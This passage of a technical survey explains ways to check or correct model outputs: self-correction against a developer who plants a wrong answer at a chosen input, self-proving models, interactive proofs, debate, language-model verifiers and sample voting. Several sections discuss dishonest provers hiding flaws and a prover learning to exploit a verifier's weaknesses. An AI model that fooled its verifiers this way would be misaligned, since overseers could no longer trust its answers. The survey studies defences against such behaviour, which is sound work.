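The earlier trick fails here because x* − u may lie outside the region, where the model's accuracy is unknown. Instead, the mitigator draws two points on a line through x* so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. It fits a straight line to the model's answers at the two points and computes that line's value at x*. It repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median of the resulting values.

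Estimating the answer at x* from the model's answers at two other points magnifies small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.7 percent of the radius. If x* is the center, both points are usually far from x* and close to each other, so a small error in either answer can shift the estimate a long way. To get an answer within δ of the clean one, the suspect model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. The developer can still choose where within δ of the clean answer the result falls. A second version uses some labeled examples to remove this bias and magnifies errors less, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

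For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ. In both the linear and polynomial cases, the number of queries does not depend on n. The basic methods need no labeled examples.

### What the defense assumes

The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a modest number of labeled examples, but the assumption about the true labels is harder to check. Goldwasser and colleagues treat it as the one security assumption. The attacker may control the model and choose x*, but does not control the input distribution or the true labels.

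Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Anyone with enough labeled examples can ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it is more efficient than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no mitigator that treats the model as a black box can be substantially more efficient than retraining for every distribution.

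If such a mitigator existed, a learner could collect a sample large enough to represent the distribution and run the mitigator on that sample as if it were the whole population. Because the learner has all the sample's labels, it could answer the mitigator's queries without a supplied model. It would therefore learn from scratch with about the same resources as the mitigator. This argument doesn't apply to a mitigator that works only for uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over the whole input space.

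The paper's second argument assigns labels by independent coin flips. Each query reveals one label and nothing about the others, so querying the model is no better than collecting examples. Paul Christiano and others proved, under cryptographic assumptions, a similar limit for defenders who can read the model's code.

Randomized smoothing can't replace these methods, because it queries the model only near x*. A developer who wants a wrong answer at x* can corrupt the whole neighborhood with almost no effect on average accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the points within half the radius of the center make up only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. A local mitigator spreads its queries over the whole region, so corrupting enough answers to change its output would make the model visibly inaccurate.

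### Finding reductions automatically

For four decades, mathematicians found random self-reductions by hand. In *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026) built Bitween, a tool that searches for them. It evaluates a program at random values of x and r and at combinations such as x + r, x − r and x × r, then multiplies the results together, usually up to degree 2 or 3. It uses linear regression to search for a short equation that connects these terms, rounds the coefficients to simple fractions, and checks the equation with algebra software.

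They tested it on 80 mathematical functions, including exponentials, trigonometric functions and the activation functions used in neural networks. In a second version, a language model (Claude Opus 4.1 in the results below) proposed other combinations and tested them with Bitween's tools.

| Method | Functions with a reduction | Reductions found | Equations that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
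| Bitween with linear regression | 54% | 87 | 46 |
| Language model without Bitween's tools | 64% | 250 | 172 |
| Language model with Bitween's tools | 80% | 793 | 26 |

For f(x) = e^(x²), the fixed combinations produced no reduction, but the language model found f(x) × f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). A failed search doesn't prove that a function has no reduction.

One of the discoveries concerns the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use. From 15 random samples, Bitween found what Erata and colleagues believe is its first known reduction:

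σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

The formula is eˣ⁺ʳ = eˣ × eʳ written in terms of σ, since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = eˣ. It can be sensitive to rounding. With x = 1 and r = 9, rounding the two sigmoid values on its right-hand side to four decimal places gives σ(1) = 1 instead of 0.73.

An equation alone does not guarantee a correct answer on every input. The paper's definition also requires uniformly distributed queries, which the algebra check doesn't test for. If x and r both lie between −10 and 10, then x + r can fall outside that range, and its distribution depends on x. One relation listed for the logarithm is f(xⁿ) = n × f(x). With n fixed, the query depends only on x, so an attacker can corrupt the one value that the corrector will use.

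Correcting a network's sigmoid calculations would protect against faulty code or hardware in those steps. It would not correct the weights, and a network made of self-correctable parts need not be self-correctable as a whole.

### What a language task would need

A language model could serve as P for multiplication. Suppose it gets 97 percent of random eight-digit multiplications right, and ordinary code splits the numbers and adds the products. Each run then gives a wrong answer at most 12 percent of the time, and the majority answer from 21 runs is wrong at most about eight times in a million for any pair of eight-digit numbers.

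Most requests to a chatbot have no such structure. To correct the model's answers, a developer would need a way to turn any question into random questions, each drawn from a distribution on which the model is known to be accurate. The developer would also need a rule for computing the answer to the original question from the answers to the random ones.

A paraphrase meets only the second requirement. It should have the same answer as the original question but stays close to that question. Every paraphrase of a question about an obscure person is still about that person, and the model may be wrong on all of them. A random question from last month's log meets the first requirement, but its answer doesn't help answer the original question.

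Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't solve the problem either. A question about drug interactions might become several questions about individual drugs, but the smaller questions still depend on the original, so an attacker can choose an original question whose parts the model gets wrong.

Even a precise definition of a right answer may not be enough for self-correction. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is well defined, but it is NP-complete, and Feigenbaum and Fortnow argued that NP-complete problems are unlikely to have random self-reductions with queries fixed in advance. Multiplication and the permanent have random self-reductions because of their algebraic structure, and nobody knows of a comparable structure in ordinary questions.

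## Models that prove their answers to a verifier

Most questions lack the structure that self-correction needs, but a developer can still check every answer by having the model supply a proof with it. A short, trusted program called the verifier accepts the answer only if the proof passes. A sound verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, no matter how the developer trained the model or who chose the question.

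Some proofs are just data that anyone can check. In the Miller–Rabin test, for example, base 137 proves that 221 is composite. In an interactive proof, introduced in 1985, the verifier also asks the prover questions that depend on the verifier's own random choices.

### Proof by questioning

A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Suppose a prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns graph A into graph B. The verifier can test this claim as follows:

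1. Flip a coin to choose A or B, and shuffle the numbers of its points at random.
2. Send the shuffled graph to the prover and ask which graph it came from.
3. Reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell the two graphs apart. If it is false, the shuffled graph has the same distribution whichever graph the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. After 23 rounds with fresh coin flips, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. No known kind of short written proof works for every such pair of graphs.

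The prover must not be able to see or predict the verifier's random choices (as attackers could with GMP's primality test), because it could then get the verifier to accept a false claim.

An interactive proof has two defining properties. Completeness means that some honest prover P* can always prove the right answer:

for all x: Pr over the verifier's coins [ V accepts the right answer to x from P* ] = 1

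Soundness means that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability s, the soundness error:

for all P, all x and all wrong answers y: Pr over the verifier's coins [ V accepts y for x from P ] ≤ s

A prover may flip coins too, but the bound holds for every prover, including one that always uses the luckiest outcome of its coins. The probability in the bound is therefore only over the verifier's coins.

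Around 1990, theorists proved that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. These problems include all of NP and others that researchers believe are much harder. But the honest prover may need an enormous amount of time, so researchers later looked for "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is even faster.

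### Self-Proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, proposed training a model to act as the prover for its own answers. They call a model β-Self-Proving if

Pr over x from μ, and over all coins [ V accepts the model's answer to x ] ≥ β

This is a distributional guarantee, because training can't ensure that the model finds a proof for every input. Soundness still holds for every input, because it depends only on the verifier, which people write by hand and analyze mathematically. Together, the two guarantees imply that the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s over inputs from μ.

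The two guarantees cover different failures. Suppose β is 0.96 and s is zero. On ordinary inputs, the user gets a proved answer at least 96 percent of the time and a refusal otherwise. An attacker who searches for hard inputs may be able to raise the refusal rate to 100 percent, but still can't get a wrong answer accepted. A conformal filter limits false claims only on average, so it lacks this protection against chosen questions.

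A refusal can still do harm if someone needs the answer urgently. If the user keeps asking, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer grows with each attempt, but with s = 2⁻²³ it is at most about one in 8,000 after a thousand attempts.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The proof is a pair of integers called Bézout coefficients. For inputs 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and supply the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier then checks that:

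- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53
- 53 divides both 212 and 159

Any number that divides both inputs also divides every sum of their multiples, so it divides 53. Since 53 is a common divisor, it is the greatest. If the model answered 51, the division would fail. If it answered 1, the division would succeed, but no coefficients could satisfy the equation, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

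The verifier uses no coins and its soundness error is zero, so no wrong answer can pass on any input.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues drew the inputs from 1 to 10,000, with small numbers more likely than large ones, and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs. They compared several kinds of training:

- **Transcript learning** trains the model to imitate examples that contain the inputs, the right answer and a valid proof.
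- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback** lets the model write its own proofs and adjusts the weights toward those that the verifier accepts.
- **Annotated transcript learning** adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to compute the coefficients, to the examples.

| Training | Correct | Proved | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
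| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, because every proved answer is correct. The model trained on answers alone was right most often, but a user cannot tell which 0.2 percent of its answers are wrong. The model trained on annotated transcripts made more mistakes, but the verifier rejected all of them, along with a few correct answers.

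Reinforcement learning learns only from accepted proofs, so it has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds. The reinforcement learning run started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers, and it took more than a month on one graphics processor. Each run with annotations took about 75 minutes. The models trained with annotations also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples did.

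The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs, but this task doesn't require one. Euclid's algorithm finds the GCD and the coefficients quickly, and the verifier's check takes only somewhat less computation. The approach would be more useful where proofs are hard to find and easy to check, but then training examples are hard to find too. Amit and colleagues suggest building some problems backward from their solutions. For instance, to get a prime p along with the factors of p − 1, a program can multiply chosen primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Problems made this way may differ from the ones users send, which could lower the share of answers the model can prove but wouldn't affect soundness.

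According to Amit and colleagues, developers of large language models have since widely adopted this kind of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It raises the average success rate, but users get the guarantee for every input only if a sound verifier also checks the answers they receive. Many deployed models answer questions for which no such verifier exists.

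### Agents as provers

Current agents (language models that can run code and other tools) often fail to complete a proof even when one exists. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, built a benchmark called Merlin-Bench from 100 cases in 15 problem families, including the graph problem above. Each verifier has a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³. They tested ten models and ran two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, three times each. These are the average numbers of cases passed:

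| Kind of proof | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Existing proof tools, such as Lean | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure only how often an agent can prove a true claim. The scores also depend on the choice of cases, because Shu and colleagues included only those that Sol could pass within ten minutes when given the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed.

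Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In the question-and-answer cases, 45 percent of Terra's runs and 17.5 percent of Sol's contained protocol or tool-use errors. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14 out of 40. An expert's hints about how each problem was built raised Terra's passes to 22. On 18 of the certificate cases, removing the tools cut Sol's passes from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2.

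If the verifier is sound, it rejects the answer in each of these failures. An agent that convinces the verifier in 62 percent of cases is an unreliable prover, but the answers it does prove are as trustworthy as a perfect prover's.

### When the answer depends on human judgment

These verifiers all need an exact definition of a right answer. For a long legal contract, the definition may be that a lawyer would approve every clause, which no program can compute. Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that a program can query but not inspect. The task is then an ordinary program that queries the oracle many times, and the verifier should need far fewer queries.

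The classical theorem doesn't cover programs that call an oracle, because its proof rewrites the whole computation as polynomials and an oracle has no formula to rewrite. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient proof system with a single prover works for every computation with an oracle.

Suppose the contract has 10,000 clauses, one of which is unacceptable, and the prover claims that the lawyer would approve them all. A verifier that asks the lawyer to review 100 random clauses finds the bad one only 1 percent of the time. To find it half the time, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer to review 5,000 clauses.

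Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough in two special cases. In one of them the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if any fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover runs the program, lists all the oracle questions and answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can't change any entry afterward without breaking the cryptography.
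2. The prover gives a short proof that the program, run with the answers on this list, produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

With ε at 1 percent, this takes 200 oracle questions, whether the program used ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1 percent of the listed answers are wrong, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 1,000 checks, this bound falls to about one in 23,000. If at most 1 percent are wrong, robustness ensures that the result is still right.

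Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgment means little. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make many tasks robust. This doesn't work for the contract. If five lawyers read each clause, a dishonest prover can hide the bad clause by falsifying only three of 50,000 answers, an even smaller fraction than the one in 10,000 with a single lawyer. Robustness is a suitable assumption for questions about overall quality, such as whether most of a document is well written, provided the document isn't close to the borderline, but not for a search for one dangerous flaw.

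In the other case, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree over a large finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. If any answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the one the true answers would give, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. The verifier therefore compares the committed answer polynomial with the true one at a single random point, which takes one oracle question. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a list containing a wrong answer passes with probability about 3 in 10³⁰.

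Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the verifier's random point usually doesn't correspond to a database entry, so someone has to compute the polynomial's value there. A lawyer can't do the equivalent, because a random field element doesn't correspond to any clause.

Both protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The one for polynomials assumes that SIS, Ajtai's lattice problem, is hard. Chen and colleagues also give versions of the robust protocol that hold against provers with unlimited power, but these need more rounds and, when later questions depend on earlier answers, more oracle questions. None of the protocols has been tried in practice, and all of them require a precise program for every part of the task except the oracle's judgments.

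### Debate

A second prover can make the contract easy to check. If one model claims that every clause is acceptable, a rival that disagrees can name the clause it objects to, and the lawyer reads only that one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018. In theory it works with any oracle and covers every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory. A 2024 version limits both debaters to polynomial time.

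| | One prover, robust task | One prover, polynomial oracle | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the task | a small share of wrong oracle answers can't change the result | the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | none about the oracle |
| Assumption about the models | they can't break the cryptography | they can't break the cryptography | they are equally able, and one argues for the truth |
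| Questions to the oracle | about 2/ε | 1 | few |

With a single prover, soundness holds however dishonest the prover is. Debate lacks this guarantee, because the lawyer never hears about the bad clause if both models overlook it or both have a reason to hide it. Two copies of one model may well share blind spots. Chen and colleagues point out that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true in a given setting. A dishonest debater might build a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find, even for an equally capable opponent.

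Experiments give debate some support. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarizes studies in which human and model judges were more accurate when two models debated than when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. These results are averages over particular sets of questions.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model can serve as the verifier when nobody can write one by hand. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and defend it with three to five specific claims. Another model, the verifier, accepted the defense, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reported an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

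On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The system reported answers to 77 percent of the questions. Of those answers, 84.2 percent were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the withheld answers. These figures imply that about 77 percent of all the answers were right, so withholding some raised accuracy by about seven points. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, 97.6 percent of the reported answers were right, but the system reported answers to only 43 percent of the questions.

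On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, some weaker pairs lost this advantage, and accepted answers could be less accurate than rejected ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lack the knowledge to judge the arguments. They state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to language models. Their accuracy figures are averages over a benchmark. A prover trained to get its answers accepted could also learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges favor some answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them.

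Developers can also train the prover and verifier together, as opponents in a game. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that for proofs consisting of one message, whether this produces a sound verifier depends partly on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier only has to do well against that prover, and another prover might still fool it. If the verifier commits first, the prover can look for its weaknesses, and a stable outcome of the game gives both completeness and soundness. In practice, training searches only some of the prover's possible strategies, so a verifier that does well in training may still accept a wrong answer from a stronger prover.

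### People as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues prove a soundness bound for a person who questions a model and may make mistakes. The person accepts a claim if it passes enough checks and rejects it if it fails any. The bound holds for every strategy the model might use, but calculating it requires knowing how often a false claim can pass each kind of check and how often the person carries out that check incorrectly.

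Rūsiņš Freivalds's test lets a verifier check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones, computes B × r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for at least half of all possible lists. The test takes about n² steps, while multiplying the matrices in the usual way takes about n³.

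Suppose the person makes a mistake in 2 percent of these tests. A wrong product then passes each test with probability at most 52 percent, and all five tests with probability at most 3.8 percent. A correct product passes all five with probability at least 90 percent. Adding tests makes the person less likely to accept a wrong product, but it can also make them more likely to reject a correct one. With 20 tests, the chance of accepting a wrong product falls to about two in a million, but the chance of accepting a correct one may fall to 67 percent.

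Random checks work less well when an error shows up in only one place. Another of their examples is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random finds the violation with probability 1/200. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 600 random checks, so checking all 200 requirements once is quicker.

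Zhang and colleagues also model how effort, expertise and fatigue affect a person's checking. Given the mental effort they assume each step takes, running five random tests of a matrix product meets the error targets they set, but spending the same total effort on multiplying the matrices directly does not. Their simulations used language models in place of people, so the human error rates that the theorem requires are still unmeasured.

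## Voting over a language model's samples

When nobody can write a verifier for a question, a developer can ask the model the same question many times and return the most common answer. Repetition makes the Miller–Rabin test reliable for every number, but with language models it makes the returned answer more likely to be right on some questions and less likely on others.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of voting under the name self-consistency. The developer prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. The method needs no extra training or labeled examples, and it improved accuracy by a wide margin on all four models in the paper.

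### Independent samples, unequal questions

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question needs independent samples that are each right more than half the time, as with any randomized algorithm. For a given prompt and weights, a language model's samples are independent, because each is a fresh draw with the same chance p of being right.

Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using records of a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 competition math problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at about 0.0007.

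Across the whole benchmark, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, which may be why people often call a model's samples correlated. If the first attempt at a randomly drawn problem succeeds, the problem is probably easy, so the second attempt will probably succeed too. This correlation comes from drawing the problem at random and disappears once we know which problem it is.

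Voting fails on some questions because p, the probability that a sample is right, is below one half on them, and drawing more samples doesn't change p. Suppose a model faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On each of 800 questions, 90 percent of its samples are right, and on each of the other 200, only 30 percent are.

| Samples in the vote | Right on each of the 800 | Right on each of the 200 | Right overall |
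|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 0.001% | 80.0% |

Compared with a single sample, a vote over 101 samples lowers the average failure probability from 22 to 20 percent but raises the worst per-prompt failure probability from 70 to nearly 100 percent. The vote is almost certain to be wrong on all 200 hard questions, so it helps an attacker who knows one of them.

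### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In the table, the best vote has five samples. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, analyzes such curves with a formula for the effect of two extra samples. Going from 2n + 1 samples to 2n + 3 changes the chance that the vote is right by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (p(1 − p))^(n+1) × (2p − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two new samples matter only if the earlier vote was decided by a single sample and both new ones go the other way. They turn a wrong result into a right one with probability C(2n + 1, n + 1) × pⁿ⁺²(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, and a right result into a wrong one with the same expression after swapping p and 1 − p. Subtracting gives the formula.

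The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so more samples always raise accuracy on a question in the first case and always lower it in the second. But p(1 − p) is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones, so the gains on the easy questions shrink faster than the losses on the hard ones. From five samples to seven, the easy questions add 0.5 points to overall accuracy and the hard ones subtract 0.7.

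*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this with real models. On several language tasks, accuracy first rose with more calls and then fell, because easy queries improved while hard ones got worse. Liu proves that for some mixtures of questions the accuracy curve changes direction infinitely often, though its total movement up and down never exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Extrapolating from a test with few samples per question to larger votes is also risky. A test with J samples per question can estimate the accuracy of any vote of up to J samples. But two populations of questions can produce identical test results and still differ in accuracy under larger votes, however many questions the developer tests.

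### When some sample is right but the vote is wrong

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. If 35 percent of samples are right and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 6.5 percent and a large vote is almost always right. But if all the wrong samples give the same answer, that answer gets 65 percent and almost always wins a large vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that when some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote is right tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

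Scattered errors help voting a lot in practice. In the records of 500 math problems, more than half of the samples were right on only 20 percent of problems, but the most common answer was right on 45 percent. The vote's accuracy barely improved after about 64 samples, though at least one of 256 attempts was right on 88 percent of problems. Bay and Yearick found a smaller gap between the vote and having at least one right answer for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one was right on practically every problem, and the vote was right on 87 percent.

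A developer who has a verifier can use that gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had a model attempt real software repairs, which automatic tests can check. Allowing 250 attempts instead of one raised the share of problems it solved from 15.9 to 56 percent. In areas without automatic checks, the accuracy of both majority voting and learned scoring leveled off after several hundred samples.

Some of the gap is luck, since a model that makes 10,000 attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing soon produces the right letter.

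With a verifier, making the samples more varied helps if it produces an occasional right answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a vote benefits only if the added variety makes the right answer the most common one, and that it can instead make that answer less common.

### Hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the harm from voting on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The study took 64 samples per question from two small models and compared the accuracy of a vote with that of a single sample.

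| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. A question that the model gets right 20 percent of the time can lose at most 20 percentage points, while one that it gets right 40 percent of the time can gain 60 if each wrong answer is less common than the right one. The largest loss was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

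In the example with 1,000 questions, an operator could spot the hard ones because their votes split 70 to 30 instead of 90 to 10. On GPQA this didn't work. Among the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6 percent of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna tried accepting the answer when at least six of eight samples agreed and taking a full vote otherwise. This saved samples but left accuracy within 0.2 points of always taking the full vote.

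The model's own probabilities were no better as a guide. Even when Qwen's answer in a sample differed from the most common one, Qwen typically gave the letter it chose a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next most likely letter. This is because the model's reasoning has already determined the choice before it writes the letter.

These models are small and the questions are very hard for them. Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 77 percent of the same collection correctly in the prover and verifier experiment by Sedoc and colleagues, so voting should lower accuracy on far fewer questions for a model that strong. Voting is also hard to beat on average. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that it outperformed more elaborate methods, such as having the model revise its answers repeatedly, on math and science questions.

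### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked best on a task with very many easy steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move ruins it.

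A model that is right 99 percent of the time on each move will most likely fail within the first few hundred. Voting on long stretches of moves doesn't help much either. Only about one sample in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right, so the system would need a huge number of samples before two correct ones matched. Meyerson and colleagues therefore gave each call a single move to make:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
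2. The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

Suppose a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one, and since one of them eventually wins:

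Pr [ the right answer wins ] = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

| Lead k | Chance of a wrong move, p = 0.99 | Chance of any error in a million moves, p = 0.99 | Chance of a right move, p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 64% | 35% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1% | 31% |

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so a lead of four is enough for a million moves. This takes about 4.1 samples per move on average, because most votes are unanimous. But if p is 0.45 on even one move, the whole run has at most a 31 percent chance of success with a lead of four, and requiring a longer lead lowers that chance.

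The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, made an error on roughly one move in a thousand in its shorter responses, so Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Some moves were much harder than others, for no obvious reason. If every move had an error rate of one in a thousand, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one move in a million. If the same number of errors all fell on 1 percent of the moves, each with an error rate of 10 percent, both votes would be wrong on about 100 moves in a million. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, they counted far more of these double errors than would be expected if all moves were equally hard. They call such errors correlated. The correlation can again arise because p differs between moves, even if the samples for each move are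 independent.

Discarding suspect responses reduced the number of double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Discarding them raises p on the moves where it is low.

The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In the two wrong responses printed in the paper, the model misread which disk was on top of the third peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The two responses listed disk 13 at opposite ends of that peg, so they counted as different answers and their votes were not combined. The right answer won, and later samples increased its lead.

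For other tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples. This varies the input as well as the sampling, so it can help when one wording leads the model to wrong answers. For the vote to succeed, the right answer then has to be the most common one across all the wordings.

The experiment shows that voting can make a long computation reliable when every step is easy. It was one run from one starting position, and the prompt supplied a strategy that a short program could follow perfectly. Most long tasks have no known division into easy steps. In a first attempt to find the steps automatically, a related system broke up multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

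### Votes from different models

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, other models might outvote it. Suppose three models each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, no better than one model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that the errors of real models are far from independent. They counted how often pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions gave the same answer when both were wrong.

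| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, since good models would agree with each other and disagree with the key. But replacing weak models with strong ones may still make a panel less diverse.

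Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n voters with correlation ρ (rho) are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters, so the nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Shared errors also affect the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

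### Reliability and security amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, described two separate problems that correspond to random failures and bad inputs. He wanted to build a capable AI system by combining many calls to a weaker one that people could trust. If a task uses ten calls and each fails 1 percent of the time, the combination can fail almost 10 percent of the time, and repeating the construction increases the failure rate further.

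Christiano proposed reliability amplification to reduce random failures. He assumed an agent that, on every input, behaves well with probability 1 − ε over its own randomness and otherwise behaves like an adversary. In his proposal, three sampled agents discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote on the proposals. With ε = 1 percent, two or more of the three are bad about 0.03 percent of the time.

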